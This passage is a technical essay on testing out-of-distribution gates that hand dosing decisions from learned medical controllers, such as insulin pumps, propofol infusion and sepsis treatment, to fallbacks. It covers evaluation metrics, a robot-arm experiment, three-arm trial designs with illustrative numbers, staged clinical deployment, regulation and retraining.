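Suppose an infection disturbs a patient's glucose for 12 hours, or 144 sensor readings. The first 12 readings, which cover the first hour, get OOD scores no different from those of ordinary readings, but each of the other 132 scores above every ordinary reading. The AUROC, the chance that an altered reading scores above an ordinary one, is (12 × 0.5 + 132 × 1) / 144 = 0.96. Despite this high AUROC, a gate that uses the score would not prevent a harmful dose delivered in the first hour.

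The AUROC also ignores the threshold and treats every altered reading as one to catch, even if the learned controller would have coped. Besides the AUROC and the lead time between the trigger and the harm, judging a gate takes three measures:

- *False-positive rate* is the share of cases needing no handover in which the gate triggers anyway.
- *Deferral rate* is the share of time, or of decisions, for which the fallback is in charge.
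- *Harm rate in use* is how often patients come to harm with the whole system running, whichever controller set the dose.

Only the harm rate measures safety directly. The others help to explain it.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures for monitors of systems that interpret camera images. *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, and it can be negative because a needless intervention can itself be dangerous. *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one that makes no errors. *Availability cost* is the performance lost because the monitor intervenes.

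*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to camera-based aircraft landing. It reports that all its monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

### A robot experiment that measured prevention

The most informative test of an OOD gate so far used a simulated robot, and no clinical study appears to have repeated it. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The controller succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes in the training environment. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances: a box twice as large in every dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a box sliding sideways at 0.25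 metres a second.

An episode counted as critical if the robot dropped the object from more than 10 centimetres. Of the 500 disturbed episodes, 198 were critical. In the other 302, the situation was unfamiliar but no critical drop followed. Success at the task was a poor guide to safety. With the heavy box, the robot reached the target in 82 episodes and had a critical drop in 30, so at least 12 episodes included both.

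Haider and colleagues compared three detectors. One measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training states, one predicts several steps ahead with a recurrent network, and the last is PEDM, their earlier transition score. Each produces a similarity, which is the negative of a distance or prediction error and so falls as the situation becomes less familiar. With a threshold *ϑ*, the correct rule is:

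- familiar if similarity ≥ *ϑ*
- OOD if similarity < *ϑ*

Haider and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of held-out data from undisturbed episodes counted as familiar. The rule printed in their paper has the inequality reversed, so taken literally it would flag the most familiar states.

The detectors did well by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. To find out whether the alarms came in time, Haider and colleagues replayed every critical episode from the same starting conditions and switched to a fallback that stopped moving the arm. They made the switch one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until the fallback prevented the drop. On average, the switch had to happen 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the disturbance.

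An alarm counted as timely only if it came while the fallback could still help. The detectors raised timely alarms for 52%, 55% and 65% of critical events on average, with false-positive rates of 85%, 84% and 81%. PEDM (results in the table) was best on both measures.

| Disturbance | Critical events | Preventable by fallback | AUROC | Timely detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
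| Large box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The moving box has one of the best AUROCs but the worst rate of timely detection. This is mainly due to the fallback, which could prevent only 27 of the 68 critical events however early it took over, probably because the box keeps sliding after the arm stops. The published rate of 29% corresponds to 20 of the 68 events. If those 20 are among the 27, as the definition of timely implies, PEDM caught 74% of the preventable events, and a better detector could catch at most seven more.

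The heavy box is the opposite case. The fallback could have prevented all 30 drops, but PEDM gave a timely alarm for only 13. The box's weight shows only after the arm lifts it, much as an infection shows only after a dose of insulin has had time to work. A developer could not tell from the two detection rates alone, 43% and 29%, that the heavy box needs a better score while the other case needs a better fallback.

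Haider and colleagues define their false-positive rates only as the opposite of the rule for timely detection. The percentages match whole numbers of disturbed episodes that ended without a critical drop, so an 81% rate does not mean that the alarm sounded in 81% of ordinary episodes. In these false positives, the detector was usually right that something had changed, but the change did no harm.

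Some researchers try to make the score distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the policy's own features to look for differences from training that are likely to worsen the robot's performance. The score may ignore some irrelevant changes, but it is trained and calibrated only on successful runs, so it has no data on which changes cause failures.

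A clinical team could apply the replay method in a patient simulator. The team would run the simulation until a virtual patient's glucose fell to 54 mg/dL, then rewind five minutes at a time to find the last moment at which stopping the pump would have kept glucose above that level. This test can't be done on a real patient, so the result would depend on how accurately the simulator models insulin already under the skin.

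### Comparing three arms

A clinical test needs three arms: the learned controller alone, the gated controller, and the fallback alone. Researchers often leave out the fallback arm. Kwon and colleagues, for example, ran each diabetes policy with and without their action filter. This showed that the filter helped, but not whether patients would have done better on a standard treatment throughout.

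Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of a patient's days are unfamiliar. The learned controller causes harm on 0.5% of familiar days and 20% of unfamiliar ones. The fallback causes harm on 1% of familiar days and 3% of unfamiliar ones. The gate triggers in time on 65% of unfamiliar days and needlessly on 10% of familiar ones.

| Arm | Harm on familiar days | Harm on unfamiliar days | Harm on all days |
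|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.5% | 20% | 1.48% |
| Fallback alone | 1% | 3% | 1.10% |
| Gated, 10% false positives | 0.55% | 8.95% | 0.97% |
| Gated, 80% false positives | 0.90% | 8.95% | 1.30% |

On unfamiliar days, the gated system's harm rate is 0.65 × 3% + 0.35 × 20% = 8.95%. On familiar days it is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.55%. Weighting these rates by 5% and 95% gives an overall harm rate of 0.97%, the lowest of the three arms.

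With 80% false positives, the gated system's harm rate rises to 1.30%. Patients would be safer on the fallback alone whenever the false-positive rate is above about 37%. Yet the gated system causes less harm than the learned controller at every false-positive rate, even 100%, because the fallback is so much safer on unfamiliar days. However badly it was tuned, this gate would therefore pass a test that had no fallback-only arm. It would also pass if judged by the safety gain of Guerin and colleagues, which compares a system with and without its monitor.

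The 65% and 80% are close to PEDM's results on the robot, but PEDM's false positives came from disturbed episodes. On ordinary days a clinical gate should do better than 80%, though the robot experiment can't show by how much.

A useful extra check is to compare the gate with handing over to the fallback at random, equally often. In the illustration, the gate with an 80% false-positive rate hands over on about 79% of days. Choosing those days at random would give a harm rate of about 1.18%, so this gate is worse than chance. The gate with a 10% false-positive rate hands over on about 13% of days and has a harm rate of 0.97%, compared with 1.43% if those days were chosen at random.

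The power-grid study *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* reports how often a complete system deferred to its fallback and how much harm this prevented. With the threshold set to miss 10% of critical states, the fallback ran in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess cost from broken safety limits. With the threshold set to miss 20%, it ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of that cost. Random handovers would remove about 76% and 62% if the cost removed were proportional to their number, so the score was useful in both cases.

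Developers should also report results across a range of thresholds, because a good result at one threshold may not hold at a nearby one. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found, in tests on medical images, that a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer every case.

A test of whether a gate prevents harm must measure harm across all decisions, including those the gate rejects. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) reports a harm rate of about 1.82% across all steps in its patient records and 1.15% in the steps its gate accepted, which shows that the gate can pick out lower-risk steps. If the gate accepted 80% of steps, a share assumed here for illustration, the rejected steps would have a harm rate of 4.5%. Whether patients benefit from the gate depends on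 what happens at those rejected steps.

### How many days a test needs

At the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the difference between 1.48% and 0.97% takes about 7,400 independent days per arm. Detecting the difference between 0.97% and 1.10%, which is the comparison with the fallback, takes about 95,000 days per arm, or 260 patient-years. The larger sample may help explain why studies omit this comparison.

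At two seconds per simulated day, a simulator could run all three arms in less than a week on one processor. Each virtual patient can also go through the same days in every arm, with the same meals, exercise and sensor noise, so any difference comes from the controllers. Pairing the days this way usually reduces the number of days needed.

The test should include days with no disturbance, to expose detectors whose scores drift over time anyway. In the irreversibility study, eight of the 15 detectors seemed to detect a disturbance in clean runs because their scores drifted. Mittag and colleagues also treated each separately trained controller as one observation, however many episodes it ran. A clinical team that trains only one controller can't tell whether its gate works in general or only with that controller.

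### When the fallback is a clinician

The three-arm comparison assumes that the fallback performs as well after a handover as it does on its own, which may be false for clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled three cases alone and six with an AI system that estimated how likely each condition was.

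For one group, the system withheld estimates likely to mislead and displayed a message saying it deferred to the clinician. In these cases, the clinicians missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. They may also have focused on the estimates still shown for other conditions.

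Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced users were more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

These were online diagnostic cases, with no alarm and no infusion running. Still, if a handover raised the fallback's harm rates by 35%, in line with the rise from 31% to 42%, the gated system's harm rate in the illustration would rise from 0.97% to 1.04%, losing about half of its advantage over the fallback alone. A test should therefore measure how clinicians perform both when responding to the gate's actual alarm and when working without the system.

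### Test cases built from hazards

Random simulated days may contain few of the situations that hurt patients. Safety engineers instead list the possible harms and work out what the system would have to do to cause them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, a learned controller that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Using expert opinion and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous decisions and looked for them in 984,269 decision points from intensive-care records.

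| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluids for a patient who has already retained too much | 9,409 | 37% |

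The records contain tens of thousands of instances of very low blood pressure, and tens of thousands of decisions to leave it nearly untreated. An OOD gate would probably allow this hazardous decision because both the decision and the patient's state are familiar. A test that includes only unfamiliar situations would miss this failure.

Clinicians made one of the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced its total to 18,929. They counted these decisions in the training records and used the same four scenarios to set the penalty, so the improvement may not carry over to other patients or hazards. They did not examine whether the hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes.

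A fixed rule could bring the number to zero by blocking the four decisions, but some of them may have been right. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, and some of the untreated patients may have been receiving end-of-life care. Experts also disagree on what counts as low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of limits.

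For a gated insulin pump, each test case would need a starting state, an event, a harm and a deadline. In one case, a tube might block at midnight while the patient sleeps, with ketoacidosis as the harm. The system passes if its alarm wakes someone early enough to replace the tube. To test whether the gate itself can cause harm, another case might start with a false alarm while glucose is high, after which the fallback withholds insulin for hours. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) likewise recommends that studies state which failure they control, on what time scale, and who may intervene.

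### Disturbances the developers have not seen

A gate is meant for events that nobody anticipated, but a tester has to choose the test events in advance. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that a disturbance stops being a true unknown once somebody defines it. The best available substitute is to hide some kinds of disturbance from the gate's designers.

Their results show why whole kinds of unusual conditions need to be hidden while the gate is being developed. The detector based on distance to the nearest training states raised a timely alarm for 92% of critical events when the box started near the edge, more than either other detector, but for only 10% with the heavy box. A team that developed its gate on unusual starting positions would have picked this detector, and testing it on more starting positions would have confirmed the choice.

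Suppose an insulin team has five kinds of disturbance to test: exercise, infection, a blocked tube, late sensor readings and unannounced meals. The team could choose its score, threshold and fallback using four of them, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been left out once. It should report the worst of the five results along with the average, because a gate that works well during exercise may still fail a patient with an infection. The developers still eventually learn from all five kinds, so an independent group should keep at least one more secret until the design is final. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also calls for independent testers before a learned component goes into use.

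Like Mittag and colleagues, testers should also decide in advance how strong each disturbance will be, measuring strength by its effect on the patient, such as how much an infection weakens the response to insulin. Otherwise they can make a gate look effective by choosing infections just severe enough for it to detect.

### Deferral and harm by patient group

A system can perform well on average and still fail for a group of patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a classifier that was 89% accurate for men with a high body-mass index but detected only about 10% of the positive cases among them. Accuracy stayed high because most of these men did not have the condition.

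A gate can add inequalities. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little training data, so a system that abstains when uncertain helps them less often. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model's confidence looks accurate on average.

The made-up results below show why deferral and harm should be reported in the same table. Adults without kidney disease make up 90% of the patients, children 7% and adults with kidney disease 3%.

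| Group | Deferral rate | Harm, learned controller alone | Harm, gated | Harm, fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | 10% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Children | 45% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Adults with kidney disease | 8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% |

The gated system has an overall harm rate of 0.95%, compared with 1.04% for the fallback, so the gate seems worthwhile. But the two smaller groups, children and patients with kidney disease, would be safer on the fallback alone. The children's high deferral rate is a warning sign. The patients with kidney disease have the lowest deferral rate of all, because their glucose readings look ordinary even though their bodies clear insulin more slowly. A reader who saw only the deferral rates might conclude that the system suits these patients best.

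Unequal deferral is not always unfair either. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured how often models abstained when predicting pupils' answers to maths questions. The rates were 19–22% for every gender group, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Equal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group. In the insulin example, raising the children's threshold until their deferral rate matched the adults' would let through more of the doses that harm them.

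Small groups also need more test days than their share of the population would provide. If a group has no harm in 300 independent days, we can rule out only harm rates above 1%, with 95% confidence. In a test of 7,400 days, patients with kidney disease would contribute only about 220.

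## Moving from simulation to patients

Developers can repeat the three-arm comparison in a simulator as often as they like, but the simulator includes only the events they thought of. Real patients also experience events the developers did not anticipate, so it is safer to give a learned controller authority in steps. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, published in September 2026, recommends moving from replay and simulation to validation at other sites, then to silent use, limited advice to clinicians and controlled trials.

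It also criticises many studies for measuring uncertainty without specifying how the system should use the measurement. A high value should make the system act differently, for example by withholding a recommendation, collecting more information or calling a person. The table applies this requirement to an OOD gate. Its reasons for continuing and stopping are suggestions, not accepted standards.

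| Stage | Who sets the treatment | What a high OOD score does | Reason to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Past clinicians or devices | Marks the proposal as unsupported | The benefit holds at another hospital | The benefit comes from unsupported proposals |
| Silent use | Usual care | Logs what the fallback would do | Scores rise before real faults | Real faults go unflagged |
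| Advice | A clinician | Withholds the advice | Even the rejected advice was mostly safe | Clinicians accept harmful advice |
| Supervised control | The learned controller, within narrow limits | Starts the fallback and alerts staff | Less harm than on the fallback alone | Serious harm that the gate should have prevented |
| Wider use | The learned controller | Starts the fallback and alerts the user | Harm stays low in every patient group | Scores or outcomes drift without explanation |

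### Replaying past records

In replay, software feeds the controller states from past patients and compares its proposals with the treatments they received. The gate's log shows what share of the proposals have no close match in the records. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends reporting this share next to the estimated benefit, and researchers can also work out how much of the benefit comes from the flagged cases. Suppose a sepsis controller's estimated mortality is 2 percentage points lower than the clinicians', and the gate flags proposals for 10% of patients. If estimated mortality is 20 points lower for those patients and no different for everyone else, the whole estimated benefit comes from cases in which the gate would have taken control away from the controller.

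A controller's estimated benefit often shrinks when researchers test it on records from a second hospital. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin controller trained on the records of 5,228 patients. In internal testing on 920 other patients, its estimated reward was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians'. In external validation on 649 patients, the difference was 0.39 points, less than a third as large. That remaining advantage is a reason to continue, but the internal result alone would have greatly overstated the benefit to expect at another hospital.

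*The Evidence Ladder* recommends splitting records by hospital and date, because a random split hides changes in clinical practice. The gate's threshold needs the same kind of split, because a random tenth of one hospital's patients had the same staff, sensors and protocols as the patients in the training data. Developers can calibrate the threshold on earlier years and then count the flags in the latest year to get a first idea of how quickly it goes out of date.

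### Running silently beside usual care

In silent use, the controller and the gate receive live data while clinicians set every dose as usual. The software now receives late readings, missing values and wrong units, which researchers may have cleaned out of the earlier records. If the gate flags 12% of real readings instead of the planned 1%, developers need to find out why before they change the threshold.

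Silent use suits a transition score particularly well because the score requires a known dose and a measured response, no matter who chose the dose. Some patients will have infections or blocked tubes during silent use, so developers can check whether the score rose before anyone noticed the problem.

They will see few such events, though. Fifty pump users followed for two weeks provide 700 patient-days. If a tube blocks once every 100 patient-days (a made-up rate), we would expect about seven blockages. Even if the gate caught all seven, its true detection rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

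A learned controller that only proposes doses faces an easier test than it will in use, because its mistakes can't build up. Suppose it proposes 0.1 units more insulin than usual care at every step for two hours. The log shows 24 small disagreements. If the controller had been running the pump, it could have delivered 2.4 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 96 mg/dL at 40 mg/dL per unit. It would probably have cut back as glucose fell, but the log can't show how soon.

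*The Evidence Ladder* makes the general point that a policy has to work in the states that arise after it changes treatment. Neither replay nor silent use produces those states. Developers can estimate the accumulated effect of the proposed doses by feeding them into a simulator fitted to each patient, but this reintroduces the simulator's errors.

### Advice that a clinician must accept

Once clinicians see the controller's proposals, they may accept, change, delay or ignore them. The results then depend on both the clinician and the controller, which can make the controller look safer than it is.

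Suppose a controller gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 would cause harm. Clinicians reject 100, including 30 of the harmful ones. Of the 900 they accept, 10 cause harm, a rate of 1.1%. If the hospital relied on that figure and let the controller act alone, the rate would rise to 4%. The gate's log can show how many of the 30 harmful recommendations that clinicians rejected also had high out-of-distribution scores. The gate could catch those without a clinician, but the ones with low scores would reach the patient. Independent reviewers would have to judge which rejected recommendations were harmful, because nobody observes their outcomes.

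Clinicians also need a way to tell good advice from bad. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* examined one day of a simulated adolescent's treatment. The controller gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising fast and stopped when it was low, but its doses did not always follow the glucose readings and had no clear relationship to the carbohydrate eaten. A clinician who had to approve one of the unexplained doses could only guess whether the network had found a useful pattern or made an error.

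This stage suits sepsis, where a decision comes every hour or every few hours. Nobody could approve every dose from an insulin pump, let alone every decision by a propofol controller that acts every five seconds. For these treatments, developers could ask for approval only of occasional large decisions, such as a mealtime dose, or go directly from silent use to automatic control with staff watching.

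### Automatic control under supervision

At this stage, the gate can change what a patient receives. The controller might be limited to a maximum dose, certain hours of the day or a restricted group of patients. *The Evidence Ladder* warns against expressing firm clinical limits only as large penalties in the reward, because training can trade a penalty against other gains. This may be why penalties removed so few of the AI Clinician's hazardous decisions. A separate rule blocks a dose that breaks the limit, regardless of the reward.

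The first patients in a trial are usually the least likely to need an OOD gate. A University of Virginia insulin trial, listed on MedPath as *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, excluded people who had ketoacidosis or a severe episode of low glucose in the previous year. Participants also had to agree to reschedule if a doctor put them on systemic steroids, which raise glucose. The trial kept meals and activities the same in both sessions.

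These precautions are sensible and make the comparison fairer, but they also remove many of the unfamiliar states the gate is meant to detect. A first trial of a gated pump would therefore show how often the gate triggers needlessly and whether the handover works, but would provide little evidence about whether the gate detects illness. Supervised exercise, with sugar and staff at hand, would be one low-risk way to test the gate on real conditions that differ from the simulation.

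### A learned propofol controller in volunteers

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) is the oldest of the human studies, and its controller is the closest to the kind that needs a gate. The controller was trained in a simulator and then used on 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26. Every five seconds it chose one of 15 infusion rates to keep the bispectral index near a target. This index is calculated from the brain's electrical activity and runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means normal wakefulness.

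Moore and colleagues trained the policy on 50 million simulated episodes, all with one standard patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. Only the speed at which propofol took effect varied, by up to 25%. They then tested the fixed policy on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in physical characteristics, drug sensitivity and response to surgery. One goal was to keep the index within 5 points of its target at least 80% of the time, and the median in simulation was 82.4%. The lead clinician reviewed the results before approving the human study.

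In pilot sessions with volunteers, measurement noise, filtering and the delay before propofol takes effect had made the controller overcorrect repeatedly, so the index swung above and below its target. Moore and colleagues changed how the controller classified its readings, which reduced the swings enough for the study to go ahead.

The main study's summary reports a median of 85.5% of the time within 5 points of the target. This doesn't match its figures for individual volunteers, which have a median of 76.1%, with only four of the 15 reaching 80%. Control was noticeably better at the lighter of the two levels of anaesthesia.

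The most useful result for a gate was unplanned. For eight volunteers, the target index rose from 40 to 60 partway through. The controller correctly stopped the propofol and waited for them to become more alert, but five seem to have fallen naturally asleep. In one volunteer, after ten minutes without propofol, a drug model predicted an index close to waking level, but the measured index was still about 40. When a clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook their shoulder, the index jumped and the controller resumed.

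The simulator did not include natural sleep. A transition score that compared the prediction with the measurement would have risen steadily over those ten minutes. But the same drug model was badly wrong in most of the sessions at the deeper target, where the controller still mostly worked because it could adjust to each new reading. A threshold low enough to detect the sleeping volunteers early might have interrupted many sessions that were going well. The controller was already giving no propofol, which was the obvious cautious fallback, so the useful response was to call someone who could check on the volunteer.

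Two other volunteers had unplanned events. One had a cold and coughed hard, and the index stayed within 5 points of the deeper target only 28% of the time. With the other, staff set up the pump wrongly after loading a new syringe, which cut a session short. In total, seven of the 15 healthy young volunteers had unplanned events, in sessions with about an hour of steady control.

Moore and colleagues do not describe an OOD gate. Their safeguards were standard monitoring, clinicians in the room and a policy that did not change during use. They say the controller could not reliably handle a long loss of the index signal and should be one part of a larger system. They also caution that surgery would involve stimulation and sicker patients, which their volunteer study could not represent.

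### Neural networks that copy a proven algorithm

The University of Virginia trial mentioned above took a less risky route. Its neural network learned to reproduce an existing insulin algorithm that forecasts glucose, rather than searching for better doses by trial and error. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the original algorithm. According to the consent form, also titled *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)*, researchers had tested it in simulation and with 49 people under supervision in hotels.

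Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each version of the artificial pancreas for about 20 hours at a hotel. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that it was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network was meant to reduce computation because pumps have small processors, and it needed a sixth as much as the original.

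The results suggest that the copy is faithful to the original in ordinary conditions, though the trial was too small to show formally that it is no worse than the original. They provide little evidence about policies that learn their own doses in a simulator because a copy, unlike those policies, has a known correct answer at every step. Developers can therefore measure a copy's error directly in states where they trust the original.

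They did this for a smaller successor, which takes up 11 kilobytes instead of the original's roughly 3,500, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the successor's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

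That is very close for a single dose, but if every error went the same way, twelve doses an hour could add up to 0.38 units, or 15 mg/dL at 40 mg/dL per unit. The remaining 1% would be about three doses a day at five-minute intervals, and these are the most relevant to a gate. If they cluster in states with high OOD scores, the gate could switch to the original algorithm in those states. That would be an unusually good fallback because people have already used it.

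*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a week of everyday use by six adults. They spent 66.4% of the time in range, compared with 63.3% in a week of usual care, and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9%. No serious adverse events occurred, but in a group of six this rules out only a weekly risk above about 39% per person, at 95% confidence. Such a study can justify a larger trial but not wider use.

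### Adding reinforcement learning to a working pump

The same university has since added a component trained by reinforcement learning to its existing automatic insulin system. The component helps with insulin for meals that users do not announce. University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a trial for 16 adults. Simulation results helped the team get FDA permission for the trial.

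The plan relaxes supervision of the new version in steps. Participants spend the first week at home on the existing system to establish a baseline. In the second week, they stay at a supervised site and use each version for 18 hours. In the third, they use the new version at home while staff monitor them remotely. The baseline week also helps with building a gate, because it supplies ordinary readings from the same people before the learned component has any influence.

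This design also limits what the learned component can do. If that component fails, the existing system is still running and could serve as the fallback, though any extra insulin already delivered would still be in the patient's body. The university's announcement does not mention an OOD gate.

CenterWatch's copy of the registry entry for *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, last updated in May 2025, listed the trial as recruiting. A larger trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is to follow. According to an April 2026 registry entry, it is planned to enroll 50 people and finish in April 2027. Participants are to use a standard semi-automatic system for two weeks, the existing automatic system for two weeks, and the version with the learned component for four weeks. Comparing the existing automatic system with that version would show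 what the learned component adds. These two periods are close to two arms of the three-arm comparison, with the existing system standing in for the fallback alone.

### Automated oxygen in four hospitals

The largest of these trials, reported by HealthDay (2026), randomly assigned 300 patients at four US hospitals to manual or automatic oxygen adjustment. The patients had acute respiratory illness, injuries or burns, or were recovering from surgery. The automatic group spent 85% of the time in the target oxygen range, compared with 63% for the manual group, and spent less time with either too little or too much oxygen.

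HealthDay calls the system AI, but does not say whether it learned from data, what the data were or what takes over when it fails. A fixed formula that adjusts oxygen every few seconds could also do better than a nurse who has other patients to look after. The trial is good evidence that frequent automatic adjustment helps, but we would need to know how the device works before counting the trial as evidence for a learned controller.

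The comparison group explains much of the difference from the Virginia result. The oxygen device was tested against manual control by busy staff and did better by 22 percentage points, whereas the neural network was tested against another automatic controller and did about one point worse. A learned controller that beats manual care may therefore owe its whole advantage to automation, in which case a simpler controller that needs no OOD gate could have given patients the same benefit.

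### Taking the supervision away

Staff who watch a trial are part of the system under test, and a gate can pass the supervised stage because they phone the user when an alarm sounds. An alarm that prompts a call within five minutes during the trial may go unanswered for 40 minutes when the user is asleep at home, unsupervised. If glucose is 85 mg/dL when the alarm sounds and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, it will be 80 mg/dL after five minutes and 45 mg/dL after 40.

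Removing supervision therefore deserves its own test. Veeva's *The Monitoring Study* describes one for the bionic pancreas, a device that delivers insulin automatically, either alone or with a second hormone. In all earlier outpatient studies of the device, investigators had monitored participants' glucose. In this trial, 25 adults each used it both with and without remote monitoring for low glucose, in random order. A trial of a gated controller could use the same design and record how long it took someone to respond to each alarm.

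Once a controller is in wider use, *The Evidence Ladder* recommends continuing to monitor treatments, outcomes by patient group, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. After a material change, it recommends a review or a return to an earlier version. OOD scores can help locate the change. If flags rise from 1% to 4% of readings for every user in the week that a new sensor goes on sale, the sensor is the likely cause. If they rise for only one user, that person may be ill or have a faulty pump.

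A drop in the number of flags also needs an explanation. A new sensor that smooths its readings more heavily could make every trace look ordinary, including those of people whose glucose is dropping fast. The false-alarm rate would fall, but the gate would also become less able to detect real problems.

### Rules on fallback modes and updates

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers controllers that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. It makes a "fallback mode", the state the device enters when automatic control is interrupted, part of the design. The FDA's September 2023 guidance on these devices also covers fallback modes. An OOD score would add another trigger for a mode that the manufacturer already has to design.

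Updates are harder to fit into the approval process, because regulators approve a particular device and retraining changes it. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

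A plan for a gated insulin pump might allow retraining on new records from adults, specify a fixed procedure for resetting the threshold, and set minimum results on a fixed set of tests. Extending the pump to children would probably fall outside the plan, since this changes whom the device is for.

In the EU, manufacturers need approval from the body that certified a device before making changes that could affect its safety or performance. Like the American plan, the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows changes to a system that keeps learning without a new assessment if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to when and how the act applies to medical devices, so developers need to check the version in force.

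### Retraining on flagged states

Each trigger marks a state that the training data covered poorly, so the gate's log is a natural source of new data. The log contains the state, the learned controller's proposed dose, the fallback's dose and the outcome. However, the outcome resulted from the fallback's dose, so the log does not show what the proposed dose would have done.

For the cyclist whose state scored 4.6, the fallback gave no insulin, so the record shows how glucose behaves during exercise without it, but not what the controller's 0.1 units would have done. Data from a few hundred such rides could be used to train the controller to give no insulin during exercise, or to help developers add exercise to the simulator, but could not show whether a small dose is safe during a ride.

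Retraining can also switch off the warning. After developers add the rides to the reference data, the same state might score 1.5 instead of 4.6, and the gate would let the controller's dose through. If the retrained controller still proposes 0.1 units, the patient is less protected than before. Scoring the state and dose together would be safer, because the data still contain no examples of 0.1 units given during exercise. Developers should also test the new controller in the flagged states before the gate accepts those states as familiar.

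Someone has to sort the flagged records before developers add them to the training data. If a glucose sensor's reading falsely dropped to 60 mg/dL and developers add that trace as ordinary data, the gate learns to accept the fault.

The old threshold is no longer valid after retraining. In Diabeloop's design, for example, the score uses features from inside the policy network, so changing the network changes the score of every state. Suppose the 99th percentile of scores for familiar states was 3.0 before retraining and is 1.8 afterwards. A state that scores 2.6 is now well outside the ordinary range, but a gate still using 3.0 would let it through.

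The tests also have to be repeated after retraining, including those for states that never triggered the gate. A network shares its weights across all states, so training it to give less insulin during exercise can change its doses at night. The new controller will also lead patients into somewhat different states from the old one. A practical compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one, give the patient only the old version's doses, and repeat the supervised stage if the two differ by more than a set amount. Exercise can no longer serve as a held-out test, because the developers have trained on it.

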